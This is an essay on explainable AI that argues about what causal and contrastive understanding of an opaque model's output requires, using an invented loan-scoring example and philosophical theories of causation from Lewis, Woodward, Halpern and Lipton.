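# Causal and contrastive understanding as a criterion for explanations of machine learning models

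## What an affected person wants to understand about an opaque model

A machine learning model takes inputs, such as the answers on a loan form, the readings from a blood test or the text of a job application, and produces an output, such as a score, a category or a recommendation. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases well, without anyone writing down the rule that leads from inputs to output. An institution can then run the model on new people. Banks use such models to decide on loans, doctors use them in diagnosis, and courts use them to estimate whether someone will offend again.

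Many machine learning models are opaque, meaning that the people who use them or are affected by their outputs do not understand why the models give those outputs. When an institution uses an opaque model's output to make a decision about someone, that person may reasonably ask for an explanation. According to Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, the person affected understands the output only if they have a true belief that certain inputs caused the model to give this output rather than another.

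Models can be opaque for several reasons. One is size. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights. Another is secrecy. Institutions often withhold a model deliberately, citing trade secrecy or the fear that applicants will game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) think that technical difficulty is blamed too much, since an institution can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model. Opacity also depends on who is looking. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish between models whose computations their own developers cannot understand, models that make no scientific sense to experts in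 the field, and models that ordinary users cannot make sense of. A formula that a bank's analyst easily understands may therefore still be opaque to an applicant who has never seen it.

Explainable AI is the field that develops and studies ways to help people understand the outputs of machine learning models. One forerunner was the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which used hand-written rules and could display the rule behind a conclusion. The current field took shape around a 2016 programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Afroogh and colleagues report that researchers in the field still disagree about whom explanations are for, what they should achieve and how to measure their success. The causal reading of explainable AI is older than Baron's paper. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2018), a survey of over 250 publications from philosophy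 and the social sciences, describes explainable AI, loosely, as revealing the causes that underlie a decision.

### Two kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input a score for its importance to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the SHAP method, which bases its scores on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess for a person about whom nothing is known. It then adds the person's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. Because the order can affect the results, it averages them over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output. If the model is a weighted sum and the inputs vary independently,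 an input's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average value.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. In general form, the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. Many statements of this form are usually true of the same person, and a search procedure picks one that requires as small a change as possible. The applicant can use the explanation without following the model's internal logic, and the bank can give it without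 knowing the causal structure of the world. However, she learns only that £45,000 would have been enough, not how the model weighs income against other variables.

### What explanations are for

Wachter and colleagues take the perspective of the person who receives a decision and set three purposes for explanations: to help her understand why the institution reached the decision, to give her grounds for contesting it, and to tell her what she could change to get the result she wants next time, assuming the institution keeps using the same model. They add that the list is not exhaustive.

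The same fact is useful in a different way for each purpose. Suppose an applicant learns that a bank refused her because of her low income. She now has at least part of the reason for the decision. If the bank has the wrong figure for her income, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If the figure is right, she can judge whether to apply again after a pay rise. That guidance is reliable only while the model stays the same, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that the institution could promise by contract to honour it for a fixed period.

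A person may also have reason to contest a decision without having reason to change anything about her life, as when the bank has confused her with another customer. After a correct decision, an applicant may have nothing to contest but plenty to change. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, describe the same proposal as having two main objectives, understanding and recourse (what a person could change to get a better output from the same model). This leaves out contesting, and a person may well want to object to the role of an input she could never change, such as her age.

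Some people will not want an explanation for any of these purposes. According to *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026), people look for information when they expect it to help them act, when they expect good news, and when it connects with what they already care about, but they judge all three badly. A refused applicant who expects bad news about her finances may prefer not to ask. The three purposes are therefore best read as what an explanation should do for someone who asks for one.

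### Sara's loan application

An invented example makes it possible to check claims of this kind by arithmetic. Sara applies to a bank for a loan. Her name and her three financial figures come from an example of Baron's, and the rest is made up. All amounts are in thousands. The bank's model computes

points = income + savings − 0.1 × debt

and adds 4 points if the applicant both lives in a region on the bank's list and has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay the loan if she does not. Either one without the other adds nothing. The form also asks for a title, such as Ms or Dr, and the model receives it as an input but gives it no weight.

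| Input | Sara's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | +60 |
| Savings | 20 | +20 |
| Debt | 200 | −20 |
| Listed region | no | 0 |
| Guarantor | no | 0 |
| Title | Ms | 0 |
| Total | | 60 |

The model outputs a refusal for scores under 64, a high-interest loan for scores from 64 to 79, and a low-interest loan for scores of 80 or more. Sara has 60 points, so the bank refuses her.

No analyst at the bank would find this model opaque, but Sara has seen only the form and the letter of refusal, so to her it might as well be a neural network. The model's simplicity is useful because we can see the whole rule and compare any explanation she might receive with what the model actually does. This is seldom so easy with a real opaque model.

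The first example is a feature attribution. Suppose that the bank's average applicant has an income of 75, savings of 20 and a debt of 150, and that none of its past applicants earned the 4-point bonus. The average total is then 80 points. By Lundberg and Lee's formula, Sara's income scores −15, her debt −5, and her savings and title 0 each, which accounts for the 20 points between her and the average. Another 4 in savings would have brought her to 64 points and a loan, whereas no change of title would have helped her. The scores are still correct, because they measure how far each input sets a person apart from the average, and Sara's savings are average. But a reader who took "0" to mean "made no difference" would be right about the title and wrong about savings.

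Sara might learn from a counterfactual explanation that with an income of 64 she would have got a loan at the high rate. This is true, and it shows her that income matters, but she learns nothing about savings or debt.

### Baron's definition

Baron defines causal understanding of a model as correctly identifying which of its input variables caused it to give one output rather than another on a particular run. He bases the meaning of "caused" on the philosopher James Woodward's theory, in which, roughly, an input is a cause if changing it while holding the others fixed would change the output. Baron's definition has three conditions.

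Sara's question is contrastive. She asks why the bank refused her rather than giving her a loan at the high rate, or perhaps at the low rate. The alternative with which a contrastive question compares the actual output is its foil. Miller reports, as one of his main findings, that people's requests for explanation generally have a foil, even when they do not state it.

Causal understanding also comes in degrees. Someone who correctly identifies at least one cause has partial causal understanding. Full causal understanding requires identifying all the causes and misidentifying none. However, Miller also finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes from each other and settle for one or two. Baron still wants full understanding because the purpose is to contest decisions. If Sara suspects that her region counted against her, she cannot tell whether it did from an incomplete list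 of causes that omits region.

Finally, identifying a cause correctly means having a true belief about it. If Sara believes that the bank refused her because she is not a Dr, she has misidentified a cause, however convincing she finds the thought. Baron connects this condition with a principle that he says philosophers generally accept: a person understands why something happened only if she has a true belief about what caused it. If the principle holds, an explanation can provide the understanding that Wachter and colleagues want only if it leaves the person with at least one true belief about causes.

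### Other things "causal understanding" can mean

The phrase has other uses in work on explainable AI, and Baron sets three of them aside. They are easy to confuse with his because all involve causes and most involve the same variables.

A scientist may train a model to learn about the causal structure of something outside it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and trained a model to predict the response. A biologist in that position wants to find the 40 genes and does not much care about the model. A refused loan applicant needs to understand how the bank's model works, whether or not the bank is right about who repays. These two aims call for different calculations. One version of Shapley scores takes account of the correlations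 among the inputs, and it recovered more of the 40 genes. But it can also give credit to an input that the model never uses. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicts death within five years, this version still gave it some credit because it correlates with other inputs. The other version, which breaks the correlations, gave it none. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice between them as a continuing controversy, but the second version seems clearly better for someone in Sara's position, because the first could leave her with a false belief about the model.

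In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) use "causal explanation" for the scientist's question of whether manipulating a feature would change the outcome itself. They use small simulated systems to show that the causes of an outcome can differ from the causes of a model's output. In one system, the outcome causes the feature, so the feature helps to predict the outcome even though changing it would leave the outcome as it was. Letters from debt collectors might be like this in lending. A bank's model could refuse people because of such letters, even if stopping the letters would make nobody more likely to repay. In another system, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature, and a model that has both makes little use of the first.

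The features recorded in the inputs also affect one another in a person's life, as income affects where someone can afford to live. White and d'Avila Garcez describe a Mr Jones who learns that the bank's model would have approved him if he earned $35,000 a year instead of $32,000. If he earns more, other features that depend on his income or job may change too, and he may still be rejected. Sara could have the same problem. Suppose she learns, correctly, that her debt counts against her, and spends all her savings on paying it down. Her debt falls from 200 to 180, which gains her 2 points, but her savings fall from 20 to nothing, which loses her 20, leaving her with 42. Her belief about the model was true, but she overlooked that paying down her debt would reduce her savings, a connection the model doesn't include.

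Sara may not be able to control the inputs that affect the model's output. Cutting her debt by 40, with everything else unchanged, would bring her to 64 points, but she may have no way to do it. She could perhaps earn a doctorate and change her title, but that would not change her score. Work on explanation sometimes fails to separate what affects the output from what a person can change. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's inputs by their scores, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the scores that break correlations, and they concluded that these scores would be more useful to applicants. However, the inputs included age, which nobody can reset, and each change left the other inputs fixed. The experiment is therefore good evidence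 that the scores identify inputs that affect the model's output, but weak evidence about what applicants could do to get a better result.

*Position* (Karimi, 2026) sorts the questions people bring to explainable AI by whether they concern the data, the model or a decision. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is a question about the world behind the data. "How can I change my loan rejection?" and "Why did the model decide as it did?" are both questions about a decision. Sara's 42 points are a reason to separate these two questions. They are still connected, as Baron grants, because Sara has to know both what caused the refusal and which changes are open to her before she can find out what she should change.

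## What it is for an input to cause an output

To say what caused the bank to refuse her, Sara needs a test that separates causes from everything else on her form. An obvious test is counterfactual dependence, but Baron argues that it is not enough for causation. A result depends counterfactually on an input if the result would have been different had that input been different. Every true counterfactual explanation reports a dependence of this kind, so if dependence were enough for causation, every such explanation would identify a cause.

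### Dependence without causation

A diamond's hardness depends on the tight lattice its atoms form, because without the lattice the diamond would not be hard. But the lattice does not cause the hardness in the way that a hammer blow causes a crack. For a diamond, being hard consists in having its atoms arranged like that. Philosophers call this relation constitution and generally regard it as non-causal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. Baron gives two more examples of dependence without causation. Nobody can write "party" without writing an "a", but writing the "a" does not seem to cause anyone to write "party". And if 13 were not prime, some number besides 1 and 13 would divide it exactly, but numbers do not cause anything.

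Two effects of the same cause can also seem to depend on each other. *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) gives the example of a gun that produces a bang and a flash. Someone might reason that without the flash, the gun could not have fired, so there would have been no bang. Since the flash does not cause the bang, a theory that explains causation in terms of dependence has to rule out this reasoning.

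The philosopher David Lewis, who published the best-known theory of this type in 1973, handled such cases with two restrictions. First, the cause and the effect must be distinct events. *Postscripts to "Causation"* gives the example of a loudspeaker system that howls from feedback. If the howling had not occurred, it would not have occurred, but this is no reason to think that the whole howl caused itself, although earlier parts of it did cause later parts. Second, Lewis restricts which imaginary situations count, ranking them by how closely they resemble the actual world in its laws of nature and particular facts. A situation in which the gun fires and a tiny miracle removes the flash is closer to the actual world than one in which the gun never fired, and in the closer situation there is still a bang.

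*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) summarises Lewis's theory as holding that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Lewis also counts one event as a cause of another when a chain of events, each dependent on the one before, links them, even if the second would have happened without the first.

Baron allows that someone might show that counterfactual explanations meet Lewis's restrictions. But he prefers Woodward's theory because, he says, philosophers generally agree that even the restricted kind of dependence is not always causal, and because Woodward built his theory to avoid the known counterexamples. It is also the most detailed counterfactual theory of causation, and scientists use it widely.

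Lewis's and Woodward's theories disagree about one case in Woodward's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where a cause produces an effect both directly and by many indirect routes. For example, a bank manager gives an order that is enough to have a loan refused, and also gets twenty clerks to object to the loan. If no clerk had objected, the order would still have stood and the bank would still have refused. On Lewis's ranking, however, silencing the clerks one by one takes twenty small miracles, while stopping the manager from giving the order takes only one. With enough clerks, the closest situation without objections is therefore one without the order, and there the bank approves the loan. Woodward's method removes the objections but leaves the order in place, so it gives the right answer, that the bank would still have refused.

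Woodward is not neutral in this dispute, but the dispute probably matters less for a model like the bank's than it does in general philosophy. The figures on Sara's form and the model's output are distinct, and changing one figure does not change another. The main advantage of Woodward's theory here is that it specifies exactly what to change and what to leave alone.

### Woodward's definition applied to Sara

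According to Woodward's definition, as Baron states it, X is a direct cause of Y relative to a set of variables if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, with all the other variables in the set held fixed. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as an income or a yes-or-no answer. "Direct" means the influence does not pass through another variable in the set.

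An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Moving a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the needle, because it breaks the needle's usual link with air pressure. No storm follows, so the needle does not cause storms even though its position predicts them. Giving patients a drug may not be an intervention in this sense, because the treatment can also affect their recovery by making them expect to recover.

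To apply the definition to a model, Baron treats each input as a variable and gives the output variable two values, the actual output and the foil. He changes one input at a time and keeps the rest at their actual values. An input is an individual cause if at least one of its possible values would change the actual output to the foil. The change can be large or infeasible, whereas the usual methods for finding counterfactual explanations look for the smallest change that produces the foil.

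Take Sara's foil to be a loan at the high rate, for which her 60 points were 4 too few.

| Input changed | New value | Points | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64 | 64 | High-interest loan |
| Savings | 24 | 64 | High-interest loan |
| Debt | 160 | 64 | High-interest loan |
| Listed region | yes | 60 | Refusal |
| Guarantor | yes | 60 | Refusal |
| Listed region and guarantor | yes, yes | 64 | High-interest loan |
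| Title | any | 60 | Refusal |

Income, savings and debt are each an individual cause of the refusal. One refusal can have three causes because, as Baron points out, a cause is only one of the things that brought about an event, while "the cause" means everything that did. The test can also check beliefs that Sara already has. If she suspects that her title was a cause, the last row shows that it was not.

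Baron says to keep the other inputs at their actual values, which is stricter than Woodward's wording. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires only that the other variables stay fixed "at some value". The difference matters for Sara's region. If the bank sets "guarantor" to yes and keeps it there, moving her to a listed region raises her score from 60 to 64, so region would be a direct cause by itself on Woodward's wording.

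Woodward's wording suits the question of which inputs a model ever uses. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses much the same condition to decide which variables to connect in a diagram of a causal system, and a separate definition for the causes of a particular event. Sara is asking about a particular event. She has no guarantor, and without one a change of region would have made no difference. Baron's reading therefore suits her question better, but it does not settle how to describe region and guarantor, which do make a difference together.

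### Groups of inputs

Baron responds by letting a single variable stand for a group of inputs, so that one intervention can change several of them at once. This is often necessary, because research he cites found that counterfactuals in which a single input changes the output tend to be extremely rare, and that many involve 20 inputs or more. In Sara's case, changing region and guarantor together changes the output, so together they are a cause. Baron calls an input part of a cause if it is not a cause on its own but is one in combination with other inputs.

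This definition is too broad. If Sara's income had been 64 and her title had been Dr, she would have got a loan. Title is not a cause on its own, but changing income and title together changes the output, so the definition makes title part of a cause. It does the same for any irrelevant input in any model, as long as some other change alters the output. A list of causes based on this definition would include every box on the form, and Sara could not tell from it whether her region had counted against her.

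Baron evidently does not intend this. In his example of a model with six inputs, the first input is a cause on its own, the second and third are parts of another cause, and the remaining three are parts of yet another. He says there are no other causes, but by his definition there would be many, such as the first and second inputs taken together.

The fix is to also require that no smaller set of inputs within the group changes the output. Income and title are then no longer a joint cause, because income alone can change the output. Region and guarantor still are, because neither can change it alone.

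The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Chockler and Halpern give the definition's current form, which has three conditions. First, the supposed cause and the effect must both have occurred. Second, some change to the variables in the cause must remove the effect, if necessary with certain other variables held at their actual values. Third, the cause must have "no irrelevant conjuncts", so if part of it meets the first two conditions, the whole is not a cause.

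The two versions of the condition differ in how they check whether part of a group of inputs would be enough, and the difference has large consequences. Chockler and Halpern keep that part at the new values already chosen for the whole group, while the simple repair lets it take any values. The two checks agree if every input is a yes-or-no answer, since each input then has only one other value, but they can disagree if the inputs are amounts of money, which have many possible values.

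Suppose another applicant, Lena, has the same details as Sara except that her income is 30. Her score is 30 points. Clearing her whole debt would raise it to 50, and also having a listed region and a guarantor would raise it to 54, which is still too low for a loan. A large enough rise in her income or savings would get her the loan, but would do so without any change to her debt. So under the simple repair, her debt is neither a cause of her refusal nor part of one, although it lowered her score by 20 points.

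Chockler and Halpern's condition gives the opposite result. With an income of 50 and no debt, Lena would have 70 points and get the loan. Neither change would be enough by itself, so income and debt are jointly a cause. Region is also part of a cause by the same reasoning. With an income of 60, a listed region and a guarantor, Lena would have exactly 64 points, and she would need all three changes. Every input that the model uses is therefore at least part of a cause for her, and only title is still excluded.

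The simple repair is closer to what people ordinarily mean when they ask what a refusal depended on, since no reduction in debt could have got Lena a loan. But it is riskier for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose 3 of the 4 points Sara lacks are a deduction for her ethnicity. Removing the deduction would leave her at 63, and any group that includes ethnicity and gets her a loan contains a smaller group that would do so anyway. Under the simple repair, ethnicity would therefore not count as a cause of her refusal, even though it lowered her score. Someone in this position should use Chockler and Halpern's condition, or ask what caused her score rather than her refusal.

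### When either of two inputs would be enough

McDonnell describes a loan applicant who has a short employment contract and whose ethnicity also counts against them, because the model learned from biased records. Either factor alone would be enough for a refusal. The bank tells the applicant that the contract was too short and does not mention ethnicity. A longer contract would not have led to a loan, even though the explanation sounds helpful.

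Neither the contract nor the applicant's ethnicity is a cause of this refusal on its own. If only the contract changes, the model still refuses because of ethnicity, and if only ethnicity changes, it still refuses because the contract is too short. Changing both leads to a loan, so each is part of a cause under either version of the repair. Chockler and Halpern conclude the same about two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match is enough to burn it down. The two dropped matches together are the cause of the fire, because the forest would survive only if neither were dropped.

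Some philosophers would go further. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther discuss two people who throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. They write that each throw is arguably a cause of the breaking, yet a simple counterfactual theory implies that neither is. Treating each input as part of a cause does not fully satisfy the intuition that each is a cause. But it does identify ethnicity as something the applicant can object to, which the bank's explanation failed to do.

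There is still a practical reason to separate individual causes from parts of causes. *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* (Fischer, 2021) distinguishes between causes that someone could change, without changing anything else, to prevent the effect and causes whose influence appears only when certain other factors stay as they are. Sara could have got her loan by changing any one of three things, whereas McDonnell's applicant would have had to change both the contract and their ethnicity, and it is absurd to expect anyone to change their ethnicity.

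McDonnell compares the loan to a different story about rocks, a well-known objection to Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw accurately at a window, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the empty frame. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause, although the window would have broken without it. Whether the loan resembles this story depends on how the bank's program works. If the program adds up points for contract and ethnicity, the case is more like the two arsonists. If it checks the contract first and refuses the loan immediately, it never checks ethnicity, and the contract is like Suzy's rock.

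Both programs would give the same output for every possible applicant, so no one could tell them apart by changing inputs and watching outputs, without looking at the steps in between. Woodward's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method with two gunmen. One shoots the victim, and the other is ready to shoot if the first does not. If we hold fixed that the second gunman did not shoot, whether the victim dies depends on the first. In the same way, if we hold fixed that the program never checked ethnicity, a longer contract would have led to a loan, so the short contract was the actual cause of the refusal.

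Baron's definition cannot capture this difference because it refers only to inputs and outputs. This may help the applicant. If the bank would have refused the applicant because of ethnicity even with a longer contract, its model is biased whichever check runs first, and a definition that singled out the contract as the cause would help to hide that bias.

### Inputs that cannot vary separately

Woodward's test requires changing one input while the others stay the same, which is not always possible. Suppose the bank adds another input, the ratio of debt to income, which its software calculates from the other two. Sara's ratio is 200 divided by 60, or about 3.3. To test the effect of her income, the bank would have to raise it to 64 while keeping her debt and ratio the same. But anyone with an income of 64 and a debt of 200 has a ratio of about 3.1, so no applicant could have the combination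 of inputs that the test requires.

Baron replies that if some inputs depend on each other, a single variable can stand for all of them, and an intervention can change them together in a way that respects the dependence. He also considers keeping the variables separate and changing several in one "fat-handed" intervention, but he advises against it because Woodward's definition does not clearly permit it.

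Once income, debt and their ratio are grouped into one variable, the test can show that the group caused the refusal but not which of its members were responsible. Requiring that no smaller group changes the output does not help, because the dependence between the inputs rules out testing smaller groups. In the extreme case that Baron considers, no input can vary independently of the others, so a single variable contains them all. Any change to it that alters the output makes every input part of a cause. Baron takes this to show that the method still works in the worst case, but Sara would learn only that something on her form mattered, and title would again count as part of a cause.

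How often this drawback arises depends on what it means for inputs to be unable to vary separately. Baron describes the problem as statistical dependence, but correlation is not a good reason to regroup inputs. People with higher incomes usually have more savings, and the bank can still run its model on an income of 64 and savings of 20. Chockler and Halpern have a more useful notion, calling variables causally independent if setting some of them does not affect the values of the rest. The boxes on a form normally meet this condition, since typing a higher number under "income" does not change the number under "savings". The exceptions are inputs like the ratio, which the software calculates from other inputs.

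Even with the ratio, a programmer could override the calculation and feed the model figures that contradict each other. Whether this counts as an intervention is disputed. Woodward distinguishes two conceptions. On the first, which he associates with Pearl, an intervention simply sets a variable to a new value, without any need to explain how the change could come about. On the second, the change must be possible in some meaningful sense, at least in that one can describe it coherently. Baron adopts Pearl's method of specifying interventions, so he could allow the contradictory figures and regroup less often than he suggests. But the training data contain no such figures, so the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real people.

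The same distinction matters for ethnicity. Woodward reports that several statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, consider it unclear what it means for someone's race or gender to cause anything, because we have no clear idea what it would be to change either and leave the person otherwise the same. A model's input does not raise this difficulty, because changing the entry for ethnicity and running the model again is a clear procedure. McDonnell is right that it would be absurd to tell an applicant to change their ethnicity, but the bank can easily find out what its model would have done with a different entry.

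### Whether a model has causes at all

If an intervention just means putting in a different number and calculating the result, "cause" may not be the right word. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that strictly speaking it is not, because a machine learning model is a mathematical object and mathematical objects do not have causes. Baron agrees about mathematical objects, which is why he denies that the example about the number 13 involves causation. Whether the word applies therefore depends on whether a model is a mathematical object.

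Buijsman has two reasons for thinking so. One is based on how researchers define and study models. Textbooks typically present training as fitting a function to past cases. A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Buijsman thinks people who ask for an explanation of a model want insight into this function, which is different from the physical processes a computer uses to calculate it.

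His other reason is that a model is software. The bank can run the same program on a hundred computers, and it makes sense to say that one of them has run it incorrectly, which it wouldn't if the program were identical with whatever happens on a particular machine. Several recent philosophical accounts conclude that software is an abstract artefact, which people create for a purpose but which is distinct from all its physical copies. If explainable AI is meant to explain the behaviour of software, it is meant to explain the behaviour of something abstract.

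By contrast, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that four established accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to any other phenomenon. One is Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, which explains an event by tracing the causal processes that led to it and the points where they interacted. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets another that is its inverse. In a neural network that analyses mammograms, Erasmus and colleagues regard the operations of each layer as causal processes and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. They maintain that a long explanation of this kind is still an explanation, even though it may be very hard to understand. More recently, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*, describe research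 on the internal workings of neural networks as an attempt to understand them through causal explanations.

Buijsman agrees that there are causal processes on the hospital's computer, but denies that they are what we want to understand when we ask about the model. He keeps most of Woodward's theory, which he had applied to machine learning in earlier work. An output still depends on the inputs, in that different inputs would have given a different output. Buijsman removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions for an intervention and finds that a change to a model's input can satisfy them all. For instance, the input's new value no longer depends on whatever normally determines it, and it affects the output only through the function.

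The difficulty for this view is explaining why inputs explain outputs and never the other way round. Equations, unlike causal relations, have no direction. We can calculate Sara's income of 60 from her 60 points, her savings and her debt, but her score does not explain her income. One suggestion in the philosophical literature is that a change in input determines the output, while a change in output could have come from many different inputs. Buijsman rejects this, partly because of a criticism by the philosopher Marc Lange. If a mother divides 23 strawberries equally among three children, each child gets 7 and 2 are left over, and we can reason from that result back to the number of strawberries just as easily. A detailed enough description of the output leaves only one possible input. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because methods for counterfactual explanation are designed to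 start from a desired output and find the nearest input that would produce it.

Buijsman's own solution appeals to the order in which a program runs. Any computer that runs the bank's model must have Sara's income before it can calculate her score, and if someone altered the score during the run, her income would stay the same. This gives the right direction, but it depends on how a physical machine carries out the instructions. Buijsman says openly that we can rely on the direction of causation in these physical runs. An opponent could reply that if we need the causal process to know which way the explanation goes, then the explanation was about that process all along. Woodward makes a related point about the moon and the tides. With the right equation, one can calculate the moon's gravitational force from the behaviour of the tides, so calculation alone cannot show which is the cause.

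Even if Buijsman is right, Sara would lose very little of what she could learn from the table. It would still be true that an income of 64 would have got her a loan and that a new title would not. She would have to give up the word "cause", and Baron would have to revise the principle that understanding why something happened requires a true belief about its cause, since otherwise nobody could understand a model's output. He could replace "caused" with "made a difference to" and leave the rest of his account almost unchanged. This would be consistent with Woodward's approach, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, need not deny that some explanations are non-causal.

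Buijsman holds that the abstract model and a physical run of it give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. Sara cannot assume that these conditions hold. Suppose her savings had been 30, which would have given her 70 points and a loan, but a fault in the bank's software dropped the last digit, so the program used 3 instead. It would have calculated 43 points and refused her. The abstract model gives a loan for her form, so no fact about that model alone could explain the refusal. The explanation is that a particular computer misread a particular number, which is a cause in the ordinary sense. Sara asked why the bank refused her, which is a question about an event, and Buijsman's argument gives her no reason to stop looking for that event's causes.

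## Why this output rather than that one

In every test so far, Sara's foil was a loan at the high rate. She might instead ask why the bank refused her rather than lending to her at the low rate, which requires 80 points. She is 20 points short of that loan, compared with 4 for the high-rate one.

| Input changed | Smallest change that gives a high-rate loan | Smallest change that gives a low-rate loan |
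|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 to 64 | 60 to 80 |
| Savings | 20 to 24 | 20 to 40 |
| Debt | 200 to 160 | 200 to 0 |
| Listed region and guarantor | both to yes | none |
| Title | none | none |

Region and guarantor are jointly a cause of Sara's being refused rather than given a high-rate loan, but not of her being refused rather than given a low-rate loan, because their 4 points would bring her only to 64, which is too low for that loan. Sara, her form and the model are the same in both columns. So if someone tells her that her region did or did not count against her, she cannot judge the claim until she knows which loan they mean.

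This result assumes the simple repair from the previous section. Under Chockler and Halpern's condition, region and guarantor would still be part of a cause when the foil is the low rate. An income of 76, a listed region and a guarantor would together give Sara exactly 80 points, and she would need all three changes.

A more modest foil can also hide a cause. Suppose the bank gave existing customers 25 extra points, and Sara is not one. As a customer she would have had 85 points and a low-rate loan. Being a new customer is therefore a cause of her being refused rather than given a low-rate loan, but not of her being refused rather than given a high-rate loan, because the extra points would put her above the high-rate band. If she asked only about the high-rate loan, the explanation would leave out the 25-point rule. She can avoid this by making her foil "a loan at either rate".

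### Three accounts of "rather than"

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that why-questions are generally contrastive. According to Miller's (2018) summary in *Contrastive Explanation*, someone who asks why P happened is asking why P happened rather than the other members of a set of alternatives, the contrast class. The question presupposes that P is true and the other members are false, and an answer has to be relevant to that contrast. Alan Garfinkel made a similar case at about the same time with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly said it was because the money was there. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

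Neither story shows how to find the causes that fit a given contrast. Lewis gives a rule in *Causal Explanation*. Every event has an enormous causal history, and we answer a "rather than" question by citing the parts that would have been missing from the history of the alternative. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. He also went because he likes places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains, but that doesn't answer the question, because it would equally have been a cause of his going to any of the others.

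In *Making a Difference*, Lipton objects that this rule accepts too many explanations. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The invitation from Monash would still have been a cause of his going there and would still not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it would pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton instead proposes the difference condition, which requires an explanation to cite a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event in the case of the foil. The Monash invitation meets this condition in the actual case because Oxford did not invite Lewis. Lipton models the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for something present only in the first.

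Lipton admits that "corresponding" needs clarifying. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that absence does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The condition also fits some ordinary contrasts badly. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, although there is only one thermometer and no second case from which the rise was absent. Sara's question about the high-rate loan raises the same difficulty, because there is only one application and the loan she did not get has no history to inspect. Baron's test avoids this difficulty because one can run the model again on different inputs.

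### The foil and the changed input

A counterfactual explanation compares two outputs and two inputs. "With an income of 64 you would have got a loan at the high rate" compares a refusal with a loan, and an income of 60 with an income of 64. The comparison of outputs is already part of the question, which is why the bank refused Sara rather than giving her a loan. The change in income is one answer, and savings of 24 would be another. Some changes of input leave the output the same. The bank would still have refused Sara with an income of 50, but knowing this is of little use to her.

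Work on explainable AI often conflates the two. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) starts from Lipton's difference condition, but the methods it then describes as contrastive "directly offer an alternative data point", meaning a set of inputs that would have got a different result. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) distinguishes two questions. The first is why a person got one prediction rather than another, which is about the general properties of the model that produce the two predictions. The second is which inputs close to this person's would have got the other prediction. This question is narrower and leaves out how the model behaves further away. If changing Sara's savings to 24 counts as the closest change, a correct answer to the narrower question need not mention her income or her debt.

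Miller makes a related complaint in a survey of methods that he revised in 2020. He found that most methods for answering "why not?" questions were counterfactual but not contrastive, because they made no explicit use of the difference between the actual output and the foil. In his example, a program correctly labels a picture as a crow. If someone asks why, it makes sense to highlight the beak, feathers and wings. But someone who asks why it is a crow rather than a magpie already knows that it is a bird, and needs to be told about the white colouring that a magpie would have. Miller grants that the missing step may be trivial for a programmer. A program that has found a similar picture of a magpie only has to subtract one picture from the other. If it doesn't, the user has to work out the difference.

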